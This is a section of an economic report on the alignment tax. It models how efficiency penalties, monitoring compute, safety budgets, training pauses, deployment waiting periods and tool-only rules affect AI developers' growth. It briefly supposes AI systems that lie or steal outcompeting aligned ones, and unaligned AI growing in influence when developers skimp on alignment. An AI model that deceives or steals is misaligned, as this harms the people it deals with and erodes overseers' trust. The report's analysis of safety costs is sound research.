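The same fall in a test score can produce different values of τ, depending on how much failures cost. Suppose safety training lowers the share of tasks that an AI completes correctly from 95% to 90%. If the company notices failures at once and discards them, it gets about 5% fewer usable results from the same chips, so τ is about 0.05. If it instead repairs each failure, at ten times the cost of attempting the task, the average cost per task rises from 1.5 attempts to 2, so τ is 0.25.

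The penalty may also differ between users. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned models on harmless requests in different languages. The comparison is made within each language, so a model's existing weakness in that language isn't counted as part of the penalty. For an economy, τ would be an average over all uses of AI, weighted by each use's contribution to output.

Test scores also leave out the computing used to monitor an AI while it works. If a second model checks everything the first one does and uses 5% as much computing, τ is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Monitoring uses computing on every task, while a company pays for safety training once per model. If the training costs $10 million and the model then does $1 billion of work, the training adds 1% to the cost of that work, or 0.1% if the model does ten times as much.

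Human monitoring may cost less than machine monitoring at first but more later, because the aligned side's capital grows faster than its number of human overseers, as in the earlier oversight example.

### Safety budgets

Even in the AK model, safety spending can have only a level effect if the amount stays fixed as the economy grows. In the earlier AK example, a side with 1,000 units of capital produced 500 units a year and grew by 10%. If it now moves 20 units a year from investment to safety, its capital grows by 8% in the first year.

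If the budget stays at 20 units, growth recovers. At a growth rate of 10%, spending 20 units a year forever has the same effect as setting aside 200 units of capital at the start. The other 800 grow at 10%, and the side ends up 20% smaller than it would have been. If the budget stays at 4% of output, growth remains at 8%.

| Years | Relative capital with a fixed budget of 20 units | Relative capital with a budget of 4% of output |
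|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 82% |
| 50 | 80% | 37% |
| 100 | 80% | 14% |

Real safety budgets probably include both fixed spending and spending that grows with the model's work. A company has to prevent the theft of its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this need not cost more when the model does more work. But checking the model's actions costs more as the model takes more actions. How a safety budget changes as output rises therefore matters more for long-run growth than its initial size.

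### Slower or narrower research

Safety work can also take researchers away from improving a model's capabilities. In a comment on Anthropic's plans, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. By the earlier estimate, a developer that permanently moved a tenth of its capabilities researchers would eventually have technology about 3.5% less advanced than if it had kept them there, unless automated research created a strong feedback loop.

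Restricting which methods developers use could do more damage. The EA Forum page describes two ways to reduce the alignment tax: making existing algorithms easier to align and prioritizing those that are already easy to align. The second may mean neglecting algorithms that work better. If a quarter of all technological progress came from designs that nobody could align, and aligned developers never found substitutes, their technology would grow by 1.5% a year while their rivals' grew by 2%. This is the same gap that compounded in the earlier Solow example.

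A constant loss of research efficiency is less serious because a side that falls behind works on easier problems. But having easier problems doesn't help if that side can't use the discoveries that would let it catch up. Whether alignment would rule out a growing list of methods is therefore more important than whether it makes each experiment 10% more expensive.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months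 apart.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects a much smaller effect. In its model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, notes that delaying training leads to an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improved methods that developers have found but not yet used. The training run can use all of them when it starts.

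Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. A customer choosing between two companies may wait the full six weeks for Anthropic's next model even if Anthropic's research is only three days behind.

The two figures would affect a developer's position relative to its rival very differently. In Forethought's figures, software doubles every three months until AI takes over all the research, and every 11 days just afterwards. At the slower rate, a lag of three days would leave a developer's software 2% behind its rival's, and a lag of six weeks would leave it 27% behind. At the faster rate, the same lags would leave it 17% and 93% behind.

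The pause may have set Anthropic back even less than this. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley adds that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by a similar amount. If so, neither company lost much ground to the other, though both may have lost some to other developers.

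A single pause has at most a level effect unless growth is hyperbolic, but a pause before every new model slows progress repeatedly. Suppose a developer trains two models a year and pauses for six weeks before each. If all progress stopped during the pauses, the developer would lose 12 weeks of every 52, or 23% of its time. If each pause lasted three days, it would lose 1.6%. Even that smaller loss would compound if nothing helped the developer catch up.

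### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days if each one delayed progress in full.

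Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to forecast that a 14-day wait before using each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The AI Futures Project's own estimates show the delay growing as AI improves:

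| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. They are based on the assumption that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. If a rival did not wait, the gap would widen, because the developer's lag would grow and each day of lag would mean more missed progress as progress sped up. If every developer waited equally long, the rule would delay progress without putting careful developers at a disadvantage.

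### What if a rule allows only tools?

Some safety proposals would restrict what AI may do instead of making it less efficient. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimated the cost of one such restriction for RAND, an American research organisation. It compared a "Tool World", where AI can only assist people, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can do any job without human help and companies get more agents by buying more computers.

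Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, with the uncertain quantities drawn at random from wide ranges each time. Average growth was 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. By 2045, output in Agent World was on average 3.55 times as large, which Sytsma describes as nearly four times.

The average output ratio is higher than the average growth rates imply because a few simulations had explosive growth, which raises the average ratio much more than the average growth rate. Over 20 years, growth of 5.8% multiplies output by 3.09 and growth of 2.0% multiplies it by 1.49, so these rates alone would make Agent World only about 2.1 times as large.

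At the median growth rates in Sytsma's simulations, output in Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. Extreme simulations raise the average output ratio proportionally more than the average growth gap. Suppose that nine simulations have the median growth gap of 2.6 points and a tenth has a gap of 14.6. The average gap is 3.8 points. After 20 years, the output ratio is about 1.65 in each of the first nine and 14.5 in the tenth, so the average ratio is 2.9. Some of Sytsma's simulations were much more extreme, with output in Agent World several orders of magnitude larger.

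The existence of a growth gap follows almost directly from how Sytsma set up the two economies. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^α · [A(H + ωN)]^(1−α)

Here H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. The number of agents depends on the stock of computers, which investment can increase. Once agents do most of the work, investment can therefore multiply both capital and labour. Their exponents, 0.35 and 0.65, sum to one, so returns to investment stop diminishing, as in the AK model. Falling computer prices speed up growth further.

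Tool World uses the same equation without ωN, so its labour grows only as fast as its population. AI tools make each researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but this adds 3% to output by 2045. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is "unsurprising", because the model ties Tool World's growth to population growth.

The size of the gap depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma's range for this number spans a factor of 1,000, and he calls it highly speculative. The share of output that goes into computers, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, also matters a great deal. In about 2% of simulations, agents were so inefficient or computing so scarce that Tool World grew slightly faster.

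An ordinary efficiency penalty would do far less damage in this model than a ban on agents. If safety checks made each agent need 10% more computing, the same computers would support 9% fewer agents. This would slow growth permanently once agents did most of the work, but the reduction is tiny compared with the thousandfold range. Sytsma also assumes that alignment already works in Agent World, so the growth gap measures the growth lost by keeping human labour essential, not by aligning agents.

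Growth in Agent World was only slightly faster when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but more than 30 percentage points faster by 2045 when they made up at least 90%. This doesn't show that partial restrictions would slow growth almost as much as a complete ban, because none of the simulations restricted the number of agents. Agents were rare in some simulations because they were expensive to run, which would have slowed growth anyway. A rule that limited the use of cheap and capable agents might have a different effect.

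Sytsma also estimates how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be to justify the lost growth. If only losses up to 2045 are counted, it would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on attitudes to risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

### Is "nearly as efficient" enough?

In 2017, Christiano described the goal of an aligned system that is nearly as efficient as an unaligned one and stays so as AI improves. This goal is much more ambitious than Tool World. In his slides, he compares the aligned system with a "benchmark AI", which developers could build from the same ingredients if they ignored alignment. Each possible AI design poses a different alignment problem, so solving it for one design would not be enough.

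The slides sketch one way to do this. A human expert first trains a weak AI. The two then work together, more slowly than the AI would alone, and use their better decisions to train a stronger AI. They repeat this many times. Most of the extra work happens during training, so the finished system could in principle run as fast as an unaligned one. The method works only if the human and the AI together always outperform the AI alone while remaining aligned.

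How close to the benchmark is close enough depends on the growth model. Let G be the factor by which the unaligned side's output has grown. In the AK example, with growth of 10% a year, the aligned side's output relative to its rival's is

G^(−1.5τ)

In two separate hyperbolic economies that start at the same size, it is

1/(1 + τ(G − 1))

The next table shows the aligned side's output as a share of its rival's when the penalty is 1%. It also gives the largest penalty that would keep that share at 90% or more.

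| Model | Relative output with a 1% penalty | Largest penalty that keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, capital share of 1/3, in the long run | 98.5% | 6.8% |
| Only land fixed, with 5% of income, in the long run | 82% | 0.5% |
| AK, after 1,000-fold growth | 90% | 1.0% |
| Hyperbolic, after 1,000-fold growth | 9% | 0.01% |

In the ordinary Solow model, it is enough for aligned AI to be nearly as efficient as unaligned AI. In the AK model, a 1% penalty is tolerable if growth ends after a thousandfold increase, but the loss continues as long as growth does. Under hyperbolic growth, aligned AI would need almost perfect efficiency, or growth would have to end much earlier. These requirements would be less strict if the penalty shrank as techniques improved.

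Current tests are too imprecise to show whether an aligned model meets the stricter limits. If a model answers 90% of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a 1% loss could easily go unnoticed. A "marginal" effect on capabilities might therefore be harmless in a Solow economy but disastrous under hyperbolic growth.

According to Christiano's slides, developers who fall short of the benchmark would be tempted to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI would grow in influence. Preventing this would become a legal and political problem, which would be easier to solve the closer the aligned system came to the benchmark. A rule that lowers companies' output by 1% is presumably easier to enforce than one that lowers it by 30%, even if both penalties compound.

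### Costs that come from the values themselves

Better techniques can't remove every disadvantage of aligning an AI. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of alignment tax. The first comes from giving an AI good values, which may be hard because goodness is difficult to measure. Technical alignment research tries to reduce this tax. The second comes from what the values require. An AI that refuses to lie or steal may lose business to one that does both, even if its developers could instil its values perfectly and for free.

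Carlsmith's examples of what people value include leisure, concern for the weak, and adequate reflection on what is good. Providing leisure and caring for the weak use resources that a ruthless rival would reinvest, so in this report's terms they reduce saving. Reflection takes time, and moral constraints can lower output or rule out some research.

These penalties compound only if they continue to apply while the aligned side grows. Carlsmith illustrates the strategy-stealing assumption with a utilitarian, who wants to create as much happiness as possible, competing against an AI that only wants paperclips. Both can gather resources in exactly the same way until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips, so having utilitarian values doesn't slow growth during the contest.

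Living people cannot postpone all their needs in this way. If keeping them alive and comfortable takes a fixed amount each year, the loss is one-time even in the AK model, like the fixed safety budget above, but it compounds if they want their standard of living to rise with the economy. A rule against harming others also applies throughout the contest, and the profit it rules out may rise as growth creates more profitable ways to do harm.

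Rivals that want only growth could gain an advantage. Carlsmith calls them "locusts" because they value consuming resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximiser would do this, since both want to use the galaxy for something. If whoever arrived first got everything, arriving 1% sooner could win the locusts every galaxy in the race.

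Agreements may not solve this problem. All sides in an arms race have a reason to negotiate because they would prefer to spend less, but locusts do not regard burning resources as waste and would gain nothing by agreeing to stop. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on such competition, even though enforcing them could create a dangerous concentration of power.

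One commenter on the talk thinks Carlsmith overestimates the danger. The commenter sees about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would make it hard for locusts to take what others already held. On that estimate, letting locusts compete freely might destroy about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter also worries about a race to launch space probes, which would favour whoever spent the least time reflecting before launch.
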